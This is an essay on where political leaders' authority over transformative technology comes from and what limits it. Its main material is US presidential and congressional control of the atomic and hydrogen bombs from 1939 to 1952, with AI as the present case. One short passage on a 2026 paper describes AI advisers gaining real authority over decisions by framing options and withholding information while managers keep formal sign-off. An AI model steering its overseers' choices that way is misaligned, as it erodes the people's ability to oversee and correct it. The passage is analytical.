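# Political leaders' authority over transformative technology: where it comes from, what limits it and how much should rest on it

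## Formal authority, real power and legitimacy

A transformative technology is one that could change the economy, war or human life at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Political leaders' authority over it is the power of presidents, ministers and legislators to decide whether, how fast and on what terms their country develops and uses it. The present case is artificial intelligence (AI), and the usual precedent is the atomic bomb, which American presidents took charge of in the 1940s. In most democracies elected politicians have the final formal say, but scientists, officials and companies usually know more about the technology and often control what happens to it in practice.

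Six kinds of decision are at stake:

- whether to fund the technology with public money, sometimes years before a private investor would take the risk;
- whether to permit it, as a regulator does in licensing a reactor or a drug;
- whether to forbid it, or to pause work on it for a time;
- whether to release a finished system to the public, to selected users or to other countries;
- whether to use it in war, and under what rules;
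- whether to bind the country by treaty to share it, limit it or give it up.

Where no law gives an official a say over the release of a system, the company that owns it decides. A government that has not acted has in effect left the choice to that company.

### Who holds the formal right to decide

Formal authority is the recognised legal right to make a decision. Democratic constitutions divide it among three branches of government. *A Practical Guide to Constitution Building* (Böckenförde, 2011) describes the usual division, in which the legislature makes the laws and approves the budget, the executive carries the laws out, and the courts settle disputes about them. Whenever a country writes or reforms its constitution, people argue about how far to separate the branches and how much each may check the others.

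Governments permit, forbid or pause a technology mostly by making law. A company may build and sell whatever the law does not prohibit, so a binding ban usually needs a statute, or a rule that officials issue under one. *The Constitution of the United States*, which the National Archives publishes in full, gives all federal lawmaking power to Congress. A bill normally becomes law when both houses pass it and the president signs it. If the president refuses, two thirds of each house can pass it anyway. Money may leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law, so federal funding goes through the same process.

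The president and Congress share military power. The president is commander in chief, so one person largely controls the use of existing weapons. Congress declares war, raises the army and navy and makes the rules that govern them, so legislators have a large say in whether a weapon exists and how soldiers may use it.

The president also makes treaties, but only with the agreement of two thirds of the senators present. Under Article 7 of the international treaty on treaties, reproduced in UNIDO's *Vienna Convention on law of treaties* (2010), heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can represent their country by virtue of their office, without producing "full powers", the document that authorises a negotiator. The head of an AI company may understand a treaty's subject far better than any of them, but cannot sign for a country without its government's authorisation.

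Politicians also choose the people who do the detailed work. The American president nominates judges, ambassadors and senior officials, and the Senate confirms them. The president's power to dismiss officials was long more contested. Congress had protected the members of some regulatory commissions from removal without cause, and a 91-year-old precedent upheld such protection until June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that President Trump had lawfully fired Rebecca Kelly Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the commission exercises executive power and "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive" (quoted in Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies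 Unconstitutional*, 2026). In a separate, narrow ruling that day, the Court found that the administration had failed to let a Federal Reserve official argue her case when Trump fired her for cause (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026). Still, expert regulators in the United States now have much less protection from the president than they had a year earlier.

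Political leaders get their authority from voters. Americans elect their representatives every two years, their president every four and their senators every six. They have no comparable way to remove the director of a laboratory or the chief executive of a company, which is a large part of the usual argument for leaving final decisions to politicians.

How easily a leader can be removed between elections depends on the system of government. In a presidential system, voters elect the legislature and the head of government separately, each for a fixed term. In a parliamentary system, they elect only the parliament, which chooses the head of government and can dismiss them by a vote of no confidence. Mixed systems have both a popularly elected president and a prime minister who answers to parliament. An American president who handles a technology badly will normally serve out the term, because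 removal requires impeachment by the House of Representatives and conviction by two thirds of the senators present, on grounds (treason, bribery, "other high Crimes and Misdemeanors") that do not obviously cover poor judgement. A prime minister can lose office in a single vote, but one with a loyal majority controls both the legislature and the executive, and members of that majority may be slow to criticise their own government.

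The labels are a weak basis for concluding much more than this. Böckenförde warns that scholars classify the same countries differently and disagree about whether presidential systems are more likely to collapse into authoritarian rule, less likely, or neither.

### Legitimacy in two senses

A legal right to decide has little effect if nobody obeys. In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) defined the state as a community of people that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a ...". Other bodies may use force only as far as the state allows. A government's ban on a technology therefore differs in kind from a promise among companies not to build it, because police and courts can enforce the ban. Weber's definition also suggests why governments take a close interest in any invention that might give a private group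 comparable force.

By "legitimate" Weber meant only "considered to be legitimate". He was asking why people obey, and set aside whether rulers had a right to their authority. He found three grounds for obedience besides fear, hope and self-interest: tradition, a leader's personal charisma, and belief in the legality of rules and offices. Most modern officials rely on legality. Elected leaders often draw on charisma as well, and Weber classed party leaders and rulers who govern by popular acclaim as charismatic. Speaking shortly after the German revolution of 1918, he said that the new leaders derived their legitimacy, "no matter with what right", from the will of the governed.

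The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates a descriptive sense of legitimacy, which concerns what people believe about a ruler, from a normative sense, which concerns whether the ruler has the right to rule. Suppose a president wins office by a fraud that nobody detects and then orders a halt to some line of research. Laboratories comply because they believe the order comes from a rightful president. The order is legitimate in the descriptive sense, but on most accounts not in the normative sense. A government can also have the right to decide while the public refuses to recognise that right.

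Some theorists doubt that the line is so sharp. David Beetham, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that power is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of" the beliefs of the people under it, which is a stricter test than whether they accept it. For the philosopher John Rawls, legitimacy is a weaker standard than justice, so a legitimate institution may still be unjust. A parliament can therefore have the right to make a decision about technology that turns out to be bad. Political philosophers have long disputed what gives it that right, and whether superior knowledge could ever give experts the same right.

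### When the right to decide is nominal

Real authority is actual control over what happens. The standard account of how it comes to differ from formal authority is Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They were writing mainly about firms, but they remark that the president of a country "really controls only a small number" of the executive branch's decisions.

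Their model has a principal (here, the leader), who holds the formal right to decide, and an agent (the adviser), who investigates and makes proposals. At first, neither can tell the several options apart. Both study them, and the leader has probability *E* of learning what every option would bring, while the adviser has probability *e*. An informed leader picks the option he or she likes best, whatever the adviser recommends. An uninformed leader accepts the adviser's proposal if there is one. If neither is informed, nothing happens.

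So the leader decides in a share *E* of cases, and the adviser in effect decides in a share (1 − *E*)*e*. If a busy leader has *E* = 0.2 and a specialist adviser has *e* = 0.9, the leader decides 20% of the time and the adviser decides 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time, despite having no formal authority. In the remaining 8% of cases, neither is informed.

The leader's legal right to decide can change the outcome in at most 18% of cases here. These are the cases in which both the leader and the adviser are informed (0.2 × 0.9), and even then the right matters only if they disagree. In the other 82%, the outcome is the same whoever holds the right. If the law gave the decision to the adviser instead, the adviser would prevail in 90% of cases and the leader in only 2%, those in which the leader knew the facts and the adviser did not.

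How much the leader should mind depends on how closely the adviser's aims match the leader's. Let α be the share of the leader's best possible gain that the adviser's favourite option would bring the leader on average. Ignoring the effort of study, the leader can then expect a share *E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α of that gain. With the figures above, this is 0.56 when α = 0.5 and about 0.85 for a more like-minded adviser with α = 0.9. To reach 0.85 with the original adviser, the leader would have to be personally informed in nearly three quarters of cases. On these numbers, the power to appoint and dismiss advisers may matter more than the leader's own grasp of the subject, though a leader who understands very little may also struggle to tell which advisers are like-minded.

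The result depends on some strong assumptions. In the model, information is all or nothing, whereas real leaders are usually partly informed. At least one option is bad enough that an uninformed leader would not choose at random, and an adviser who has learned nothing admits it. Most important, the adviser's favourite option is never worse for the leader than doing nothing, so it is rational for the leader to accept it without being able to evaluate it. Aghion and Tirole note that if some proposals would do the leader real harm, and the adviser can supply evidence that the leader is able to check, the leader can refuse to approve anything until the adviser has ruled out the harmful ones. A leader who cannot evaluate a technology can therefore still demand proof about a particular danger, but only to the extent that such proof exists.

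The probabilities depend on how hard each party chooses to study, and the adviser works harder when the leader is less likely to overrule the result. Close supervision therefore gives the leader more control but can leave the organisation less well informed. Overload and urgency have the opposite effect. A leader with more subordinates has less attention for each, and when delay is harmful and time is short, the leader makes a cursory check and approves. Heads of government dealing with a fast-moving technology are likely to face both.

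An adviser may also have reason to keep the leader ignorant. In one extension of the model, the adviser holds background information that would make the leader's own study easier. The adviser gains from sharing it only if the leader's favourite option would give them more than a fraction *e* of the benefit they would get from their own favourite. For the specialist with *e* = 0.9, that threshold is 90%, so a specialist whose aims differ much from the leader's will stay silent.

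*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI advisers: a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep formal sign-off. One possible remedy, which the paper takes from later work by Tirole and Mathias Dewatripont, is to have rival advocates argue opposing cases. Each will be selective, but the losing side has a reason to expose what the other left out.

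Real authority is hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, with a correction for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal, or looking at whom outsiders try to win over. A change of personnel sometimes reveals who holds it. Russia has both a president and a prime minister, and Böckenförde describes how some prime ministers under Boris Yeltsin influenced policy, while those under Vladimir Putin only carried out his decisions. When Putin became prime minister and Dmitriy Medvedev president, executive power shifted again without a constitutional amendment.

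Responsibility is harder to transfer. For Weber, a civil servant's honour lies in conscientiously carrying out even an order that seems wrong, while a political leader's lies in taking personal responsibility that cannot be passed to anyone else. A president who approves an adviser's plan without reading it is still responsible for it. This raises three questions about any technology that could remake the world. Why should political leaders have the last word on it when others know more and often control more? What limits should their authority have? And how much should depend on their character or, as Weber asked, what kind of person may put a hand "on the wheel of history"?

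## 1939 to 1946: presidents take charge of the atomic bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein sent President Franklin Roosevelt a letter urging action on uranium research, and Roosevelt created a small Advisory Committee on Uranium to look into it. He approved a much larger research effort in late 1941 and, in mid-1942, a full programme to produce atomic bombs under the Army, which became known as the Manhattan Project. The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, treats the 1942 approval as the most important, because several countries had research programmes during the war but only the United States went on to production.

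### Roosevelt and a small circle

Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed the government's wartime science, met with Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace at the White House on October 9, 1941. He summarised British findings that a bomb was feasible and stressed how uncertain everything still was. Roosevelt told him to find out whether the United States could build one and at what cost, and to come back for permission before starting production, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*.

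Roosevelt also limited atomic policy to a smaller group of people. On his instructions, Bush took uranium work away from the research committee that had overseen it, and a five-member Top Policy Group took over broad policy questions: Wallace, Bush, the chemist James Conant, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army chief of staff, George Marshall. The scientists who ran the laboratories were not members. All the members except Wallace were still in their posts when Roosevelt died.

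Little paperwork records Roosevelt's approval of the bomb programme. Bush forwarded a confirming report by American scientists on November 27, 1941. Roosevelt replied on January 19, 1942, six weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, with a handwritten "OK" and the advice to keep the papers in Bush's own safe. By then Bush had already appointed the programme's chiefs. Roosevelt wrote even less in June 1942, when he gave his approval by initialling the cover letter of a report by Bush and Conant. The report covered plants, organisation and likely explosive power but did not discuss what the bomb was for. Wellerstein warns against reading too much into such signatures. Bush would often persuade Roosevelt of an idea and then present it as Roosevelt's own, since colleagues could argue with Bush but hardly with the president.

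Still, Roosevelt made important decisions himself, and he frequently went against Bush over cooperation with Britain. At Quebec in August 1943, he and Winston Churchill secretly agreed that neither country would use the bomb against a third without the other's consent, which gave Britain a veto over American use of the weapon. At Hyde Park in September 1944, they agreed that a bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese". Bush was dismayed to learn that Roosevelt had negotiated that month without his American advisers. In his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), available from Atomic Archive, Bush recorded telling Stimson that the president had thought the matter "only part way through".

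On this evidence, Roosevelt decided whether to build the bomb and with whom to share it. He left no instructions about targets or timing. Wallace, who was vice president until January 1945, had been in the inner group from the start, but Roosevelt never told Wallace's successor, Harry Truman, about the project.

### Congress pays without knowing

The secret bomb project still needed money from Congress. Bush (1942), in *Present Status and Future Program*, recommended that the president ask Congress for at least $315 million early the next year. He told Roosevelt that it would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" to defend the request before an appropriations committee, and that the president should spend the money at his own discretion. Wellerstein (2011), in *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*, adds that Bush doubted any such committee would believe the bomb was more than science fiction.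 Bush seems to have wanted secrecy partly to prevent leaks, which is an ordinary wartime reason, and partly because a committee might refuse the money, which is a reason to avoid democratic control altogether.

At first, officials used money that Congress had voted for other Army purposes. By 1944 they needed more, so Stimson and Bush went to the congressional leaders, bringing Marshall to the House meeting to impress them. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Catie Edmondson, a *New York Times* reporter who reconstructed the episode, says that only seven or eight legislators knew what the resulting $800 million was for. Congress approved the money under the heading "expediting production", and Edmondson found no question about it in the floor debates of either house. A few other legislators may have had a hint, since Patterson (1945), a memorandum by the under secretary of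 war, records that officials had mentioned the project "in a general way" to a House subcommittee in secret session.

By the end of the war the project had spent about $2.2 billion, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, more than five times Bush's estimate of $400 million. A few legislators had noticed signs of the project. Albert Engel, a Republican congressman who hunted for waste at military sites, kept asking why he could not visit the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, until the White House let him in. Truman, then a senator investigating military spending, also asked about the project, but Stimson persuaded him to trust the War Department. Truman still learned enough to tell a constituent roughly what the project was for, which gives some support to Bush's fear of leaks. Congress kept its legal control over the money, but nearly all its members had too little information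 to exercise that control.

### What reached Truman

Roosevelt died on April 12, 1945. Truman received his first full briefing on the bomb on April 25, from Stimson and General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility :: Documents*, says the meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes. Groves brought 23 pages on everything from raw materials to foreign research, and estimated the force of each bomb at between 5,000 and 20,000 tons of TNT. Stimson brought three pages on the wider danger, warning that "modern civilization might be completely destroyed". Groves recalled years later that Truman kept interrupting and complained, "I don't like to read papers." Groves is a self-serving witness, but few people could have absorbed so much new material in that time.

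Groves presented the use of the bomb as a settled plan, writing, "The target is and was always expected to be Japan" (quoted in William Burr's 2005 collection of declassified documents, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*).

In early May, Stimson formed the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials, to advise on the bomb's use and postwar atomic policy. On May 31 its members agreed that the best target would be a vital war plant with many workers, "closely surrounded by workers' houses". They also favoured attacking without warning. The historian Bernstein sees the choice of target as an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing, because the houses would contain women and children.

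Some of the project's own scientists objected. Seven of them at the University of Chicago, chaired by the Nobel laureate James Franck, signed the Franck Report (Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*), which asked the government to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before using it in war. They expected other countries to build their own bombs soon and saw international control as the only alternative to an arms race. They argued that an unannounced attack on Japan would make such control much harder to negotiate.

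Franck carried the report to Washington on June 12, where an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town. According to the Nuclear Museum, Franck's superior, the physicist Arthur Compton, attached a note objecting that Franck's committee had ignored the lives the bomb might save. Compton also thought that without wartime use the world would have no adequate warning of what a future war would bring. Nobody knows whether Stimson read the full report, but an assistant summarised its main arguments for him on June 26. By then they had little chance of changing anything, because the Interim Committee had made its recommendation before Franck arrived and had reaffirmed it on June 21.

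In between, the committee had heard from a scientific panel made up of Compton, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. The panel concluded that no technical demonstration would persuade Japan to surrender, and supported military use, as Atomic Archive recounts. *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945), preserved by the Nuclear Museum, also recommended that before using the bomb, the government tell Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about it and invite suggestions for cooperation. The committee adopted only part of this recommendation, proposing that Truman mention the weapon to Stalin at the coming conference of Allied leaders. Eminent physicists were thus on both sides of the quarrel, and the officials took the advice of those who agreed with them.

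Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, made a last attempt with a petition dated July 17, which about 68 project scientists signed. They warned Truman about an arms race and asked him to publish detailed terms of surrender, but they did not reject military use outright. Truman had left for Europe and never saw the petition.

### An order without the president's signature

The order to bomb Japan went out on July 25, 1945. Burr explains that senior air commanders apparently did not want to take responsibility for the first atomic attack on a city, and asked for written authority. Groves drafted the order, and Marshall and Stimson, who were with Truman at the Potsdam conference in Germany, approved it. General Thomas Handy, Marshall's stand-in in Washington, then signed it and sent it to General Carl Spaatz, the commander of the strategic air forces. According to the Department of Energy's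 *Handy to Spaatz, National Archives (July 25, 1945)*, the order cites the approval of Marshall and Stimson. Truman did not sign it.

Handy told Spaatz to drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon as the weather was clear enough for the crew to see the target, starting about August 3. He also told him to drop more bombs on the listed cities as they became ready (Atomic Archive, *Memo for General Carl Spaatz*, 1945). Commanders could therefore choose the day and the city, and they needed no new permission for later bombs. Groves expected to have more than ten bombs by the end of November.

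The first bomb destroyed Hiroshima on August 6 and killed at least 70,000 people immediately. On August 9 a second crew set out to bomb Kokura, ran into difficulties there and decided in flight to bomb Nagasaki instead. That bomb killed at least 39,000 people immediately. Many more died later in both cities.

At Potsdam, Truman wrote by hand, "Release when ready but not sooner than August 2". He was approving the release of a public statement about the bomb, in reply to a telegram requesting his approval (reproduced in Stimson, in *Department of the Army Files*). The message is sometimes mistaken for the missing presidential order to use the bomb. Atomic Tourism's *Atomic Snapshots* (2021) calls it, in effect, the authorisation to bomb Hiroshima.

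Truman did take part in other ways. He firmly backed Stimson's wish to spare Kyoto, the old capital and the planners' preferred target. Stimson thought that destroying it might turn the Japanese towards the Soviet Union after the war. On July 24, Stimson showed Truman the expected dates of the bombings, and Truman said that this was just what he wanted. If he had objected, nobody would have had the right to overrule him.

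Truman changed the arrangement on August 10, the day after Nagasaki. Groves had written to Marshall that a third bomb would be ready to use after August 17 or 18, sooner than planned. Marshall wrote on the memorandum that the bomb was "not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President", as quoted in the Marshall Foundation's *Not to Be Released ... Without Express Authority from the President* (2023). That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a stop to atomic bombing. Wallace, by now secretary of commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible and did not like killing "all those kids".

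This required no new law, because as commander in chief Truman already had the power to stop the bombing. Until August 10 the attacks would continue unless he intervened, but after that they would resume only if he ordered them.

The change left open the possibility of using the bomb again. Japan had offered a conditional surrender that same day, so a pause also made diplomatic sense. On August 13 two officers were discussing how further bombs might support an invasion. The next day, hours before Japan's final surrender reached him, Truman himself was weighing a third attack, according to a British telegram that Unredacted's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017) describes.

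### How far Truman chose

Truman always claimed the decision to use the bomb as his own. In a speech to Washington journalists in December 1945, he called it the most terrible decision that anyone had ever had to make and said that "the President had to decide". Historians disagree about how much he actually decided. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin, whom Burr quotes, hold that he made "a real decision" between several forms of diplomacy and warfare. Barton Bernstein finds that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would and should use the bomb. Robert Norris calls Truman's choice "a decision not to override previous plans to use the bomb".

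Alperovitz relies heavily on the alternatives to the bomb. Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state, urged Truman in June to promise that Japan could keep its emperor, and Stimson pressed the same point at Potsdam. American codebreakers were meanwhile reading Japanese cables about a possible peace mediated by the Soviet Union. Truman demanded unconditional surrender without the promise. Other historians doubt that the promise would have made much difference. Herbert Bix thinks that Japan's leaders would probably not have surrendered even with it, and in the intercepted cables their foreign minister was still rejecting unconditional surrender. Truman did choose the terms of surrender with arguments on both sides in front of him, but it is much harder to find a moment when he chose to use the bomb.

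Wellerstein (2025), in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, examines instead how much Truman understood. As the historian Eric Ross summarises the argument in a review (Ross (2026), in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility*), Truman inherited a project that was "essentially self-sustaining", and his main contribution was to leave it alone. When Stimson argued for sparing Kyoto, he exaggerated how much it differed from Hiroshima, and Truman came away believing that Hiroshima was a military base. The bombing of Nagasaki then surprised him. On this reading, Truman did not fully recognise what he had authorised until August 10.

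The best evidence is Truman's private journal for July 25, where he wrote that the target would be "a purely military one" and not women and children. Wellerstein thinks Truman believed this. He also cites the schedule Truman saw on July 24, which gave August 6 for the first bomb "of tested type" and August 24 for the second. Those dates covered only the plutonium design that scientists had tested in New Mexico. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima would be ready at about the same time as the first plutonium bomb, so a reader who missed the phrase "of tested type" would have expected more than two weeks between the first two atomic bombs.

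Wellerstein acknowledges that most scholars read the journal differently. Bernstein and Richard Frank accept that Truman may have misunderstood the weapon's power, but think he may equally have deceived himself about the targets. Truman had some opportunity to know better. On June 6 Stimson had expressed unease to him about killing civilians by bombing whole areas, and on July 21 Truman had received Groves's account of a test explosion equal to at least 15,000 tons of TNT. There is no sign that he asked what such a bomb would do to a base inside a city.

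Early responses to the book have been largely friendly. Ross thinks it covers 1945 to 1950 a little too quickly and wishes it traced Truman's influence through later presidencies, but does not dispute Wellerstein's reading of the July documents. John Horgan, a colleague and friend of Wellerstein's, puts "decision" in scare quotes and says the story has made him doubt free will (Horgan (2026), in *Truman, The Bomb and Free Will*).

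The evidence on Hiroshima seems to best fit Norris's description, in which Truman knew of a plan, could have stopped it and let it proceed. For Nagasaki, even that description may overstate his role. Bernstein and Sherwin argue that leaders in Washington could have avoided the second attack if they had kept control of the bombs instead of delegating it to Groves. In their view, Hiroshima and the Soviet declaration of war would have been enough to bring about surrender. Robert Maddox replies that without a second bomb, Japanese hardliners could have explained away the first. Whether to use a second bomb was a question for a president, but the order of July 25 had settled it before Truman could consider it.

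### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Truman's instruction of August 10 bound only the people who served under him. For peacetime, the War Department supported the May–Johnson bill, which would have created an atomic energy commission on which serving officers could sit. Many scientists, tired of Army secrecy, feared that soldiers would dominate the commission and stifle research. They formed a federation with a small Washington office and backed a rival bill by Senator Brien McMahon. The Farm Bureau, the League of Women Voters and the Congress of Industrial Organizations joined them (National WWII Museum, *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*). Groves and the War Department argued that national security required a strong military voice. The campaigners exaggerated the difference between the bills, since May–Johnson also provided for civilian control (*United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an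 encyclopedia article).

McMahon's bill prevailed, with amendments, and Truman signed it on August 1, 1946. It put the weapons plants and the country's fissile material (the uranium and plutonium used in bombs) under a commission of five civilians whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. Supporters of the military won a concession in the Vandenberg amendment, which set up a Military Liaison Committee to advise the commission on defence.

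Under the Act, the commission could also make bombs only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year, and only the president could direct it to hand them to the armed forces. The military pressed for custody of the bombs, on the usual principle that those who may have to use a weapon should hold it. Truman resisted for as long as he politically could. According to Ross's summary of Wellerstein, Truman wanted the bomb under his own authority because he hoped this would prevent its use.

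Congress created its own Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house, and required the commission to keep it fully and currently informed. Eighteen legislators now had a legal right to know, whereas seven or eight had known the purpose of the money during the war. Most members of Congress still had to rely on what those eighteen could tell them.

Secrecy was a separate dispute. Representative Helen Gahagan Douglas, who sponsored McMahon's bill in the House, defended its original provisions for sharing scientific information. Opponents said these would give away the secret of the bomb. She answered that America's monopoly was temporary anyway, while open research could preserve its scientific lead. She lost, and the final Act strictly controlled information and cut Britain off from it. Truman's administration later blamed the Act for ending the Quebec agreement, which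 Roosevelt had made in secret and which Congress largely did not know about when it voted.

Under the Act, a president now needed civilian commissioners to build the bombs and Congress to pay for them, but the Act barely addressed the decision to use one. It set no procedure for that decision, did not require the president to consult anyone and gave Congress no vote. The rule of August 10, 1945 therefore continued to rest on the president's own authority as commander in chief.

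## 1949 to 1983: courts and Congress define the limits of presidential power

The Atomic Energy Act put the making of atomic weapons under civilian control, and three years later those civilians had to advise on a far more destructive weapon, the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". On September 23, 1949, Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, responded with a memorandum to his colleagues that reopened the old question of whether to build the Super. An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses such an explosion to set off a second reaction that joins light atoms, and its designers can make it larger by adding more fuel, which is cheap.

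### The hydrogen bomb

The commission turned to its scientific advisers, a committee of nine under Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Eight of the nine met in Washington on October 29 and 30. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but none of the eight wanted to make that effort.

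Their main objection was that a single Super would devastate hundreds of square miles, so nobody could use it against a military target without killing the people who lived around it. Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide" and that no country should ever produce it. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted Truman to invite other countries to join the United States in pledging not to build it. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a foreign test even without inspectors.

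The six advisers also argued on military grounds that if the Soviet Union ever used a Super, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. The same report asked for atomic weapons suited to the battlefield and for studies of how to produce more fissile material, so pacifism does not explain their position.

The commissioners normally decided for themselves whether to develop a new type of weapon, after consulting the Defense Department. But in the memorandum that the Atomic Energy Commission (1949) sent to Truman on November 9, they left the decision on the hydrogen bomb to him. They split three to two, with chairman David Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed to the bomb. Lilienthal saw little military gain in it and feared that other countries would conclude that the United States had given up on peace. He also thought Americans already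 overvalued atomic weapons as a cheap route to security. Smyth pointed out that a decision against the bomb would be easier to reverse than a decision for it.

Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviet government secretly about international control, and to develop the bomb if that failed. Dean warned that renouncing it would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and shake Western Europe's confidence. Two weeks later Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, urged development at the highest priority and no longer mentioned negotiating first. He doubted that "a government of atheists" would hold back on moral grounds. He also told Truman that later studies had put the number of such bombs that might dangerously pollute the atmosphere at many hundreds, not the ten or so the commission had reported.

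The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), the heads of the armed services, said it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not. They also argued that American restraint would not stop anyone else from building it. Oppenheimer's majority similarly doubted that an American programme would deter a Soviet one. The two sides disagreed mainly about what would follow if only the Soviet Union had the hydrogen bomb. The scientists thought atomic bombs would still deter an attack, but the generals did not want to depend on that.

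Truman appointed three men to advise him: Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, who favoured the bomb; Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who was undecided; and Lilienthal. Conant, Oppenheimer and Lilienthal talked at length with Acheson but did not persuade him. Gordon Arneson, who worked on the question at the State Department, later told the Truman Library that he and his colleagues all felt "there really wasn't any choice", since the Russians would certainly build the bomb if the United States did not. Johnson sent the Joint Chiefs' recommendation to the president without going through the other two advisers. According to a history on the blog of Oxford University Press, Truman had already decided when the three came to see him on January 31, 1950. He asked, "What the hell are we waiting for?", and Lilienthal timed the meeting at seven minutes.

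The seven-minute meeting is less damning than it sounds, because Truman had already had the commission's memorandum for twelve weeks. It set out the opposing arguments side by side, and gave him much more to go on than he had in July 1945. It is harder to tell what he made of those arguments. In the best-known account of the meeting, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb and took the answer as settling the matter. There is little sign that he weighed the moral objection for long. Congress was also pressing him. Members of its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had come back from the laboratories enthusiastic, and Senator McMahon was planning a special session of the full committee. In the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman bases the decision on his duty as commander in chief to see that the country could defend itself.

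The public had no part in the decision. The advisers and a majority of the commissioners had wanted Truman to explain the weapon to the country, and the commissioners expected an open debate to be useful. Truman's short statement came after the decision, as did a broad review of American strategy that he ordered the same day.

The design debated in 1949 would not have worked. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a better one in 1951, and the first full test, in November 1952, was roughly 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The physicist Herbert York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, concluded that Oppenheimer's committee had been basically right. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a smaller weapon that relied partly on fusion. If Truman had waited until then and the Americans had repeated their actual timetable, they would have had a hydrogen bomb by about April 1956,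 some five months after the first full Soviet one. York, who had directed a weapons laboratory, thought they would probably have been quicker.

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, gave the other side some support. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or weakness and carried on. The two views are compatible, since waiting might have done the United States little harm and still failed to prevent an arms race.

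### The steel mills

Truman had statutory authority to order work on the hydrogen bomb, and most of the Joint Committee urged him to do it. He had neither kind of support on April 8, 1952, when he ordered his secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The United States was fighting in Korea, and a national steel strike was hours away. Managers stayed in place but ran the mills for the government. Truman argued that soldiers needed the steel and that his duties as chief executive and commander in chief together allowed him to maintain the supply. He reported the seizure to Congress the next day, and Congress took no action.

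Congress had already provided another method in the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, which it had passed over Truman's veto. The act let the president ask a court to delay a strike for 80 days. While debating it, legislators had considered and rejected letting the president seize factories. Other statutes permitted seizures, but only under conditions Truman had not met.

The companies sued. On June 2, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by 6 to 3. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power must come either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself. No act authorised the seizure. The Constitution gave the president command of the armed forces, but that command did not include the power to take private property at home to stop a labour dispute from interrupting production, a power that belonged to lawmakers.

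Chief Justice Fred Vinson argued in dissent that presidents since Lincoln had acted first in emergencies and explained themselves to Congress later. Congress had voted for the war effort and for the weapons programme that needed the steel, so Vinson thought Truman was carrying out its policy. Truman disagreed with the ruling but returned the mills at once, and the steelworkers went on strike for 53 days.

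The case matters for technology because the mills belonged to private companies. A president who wants control of something a company has built must generally point to a law that grants that control, even in wartime.

### Justice Jackson's three categories

Black sharply distinguished making law from carrying it out, and the other five justices in the majority each wrote separately. Later courts have relied most on the opinion of Robert Jackson, who had himself defended the seizure of an aircraft factory in 1941 as Roosevelt's attorney general. Jackson proposed that a president's power varies with what Congress has done, and sorted cases into three categories.

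The president's power is greatest when he acts with the express or implied authorisation of Congress, because he then has whatever power the Constitution gives him plus whatever Congress can hand over by statute. Truman's order on the hydrogen bomb is an example, since it rested on the 1946 Act.

When Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, the president can rely only on his own powers. Jackson also described a "zone of twilight", in which the president and Congress may both have authority, or in which it is unclear which of them has it. His example came from the start of the Civil War, when Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to challenge detention in court. The Constitution allows suspension in a rebellion but does not specify who may order it. Congress eventually approved Lincoln's suspension.

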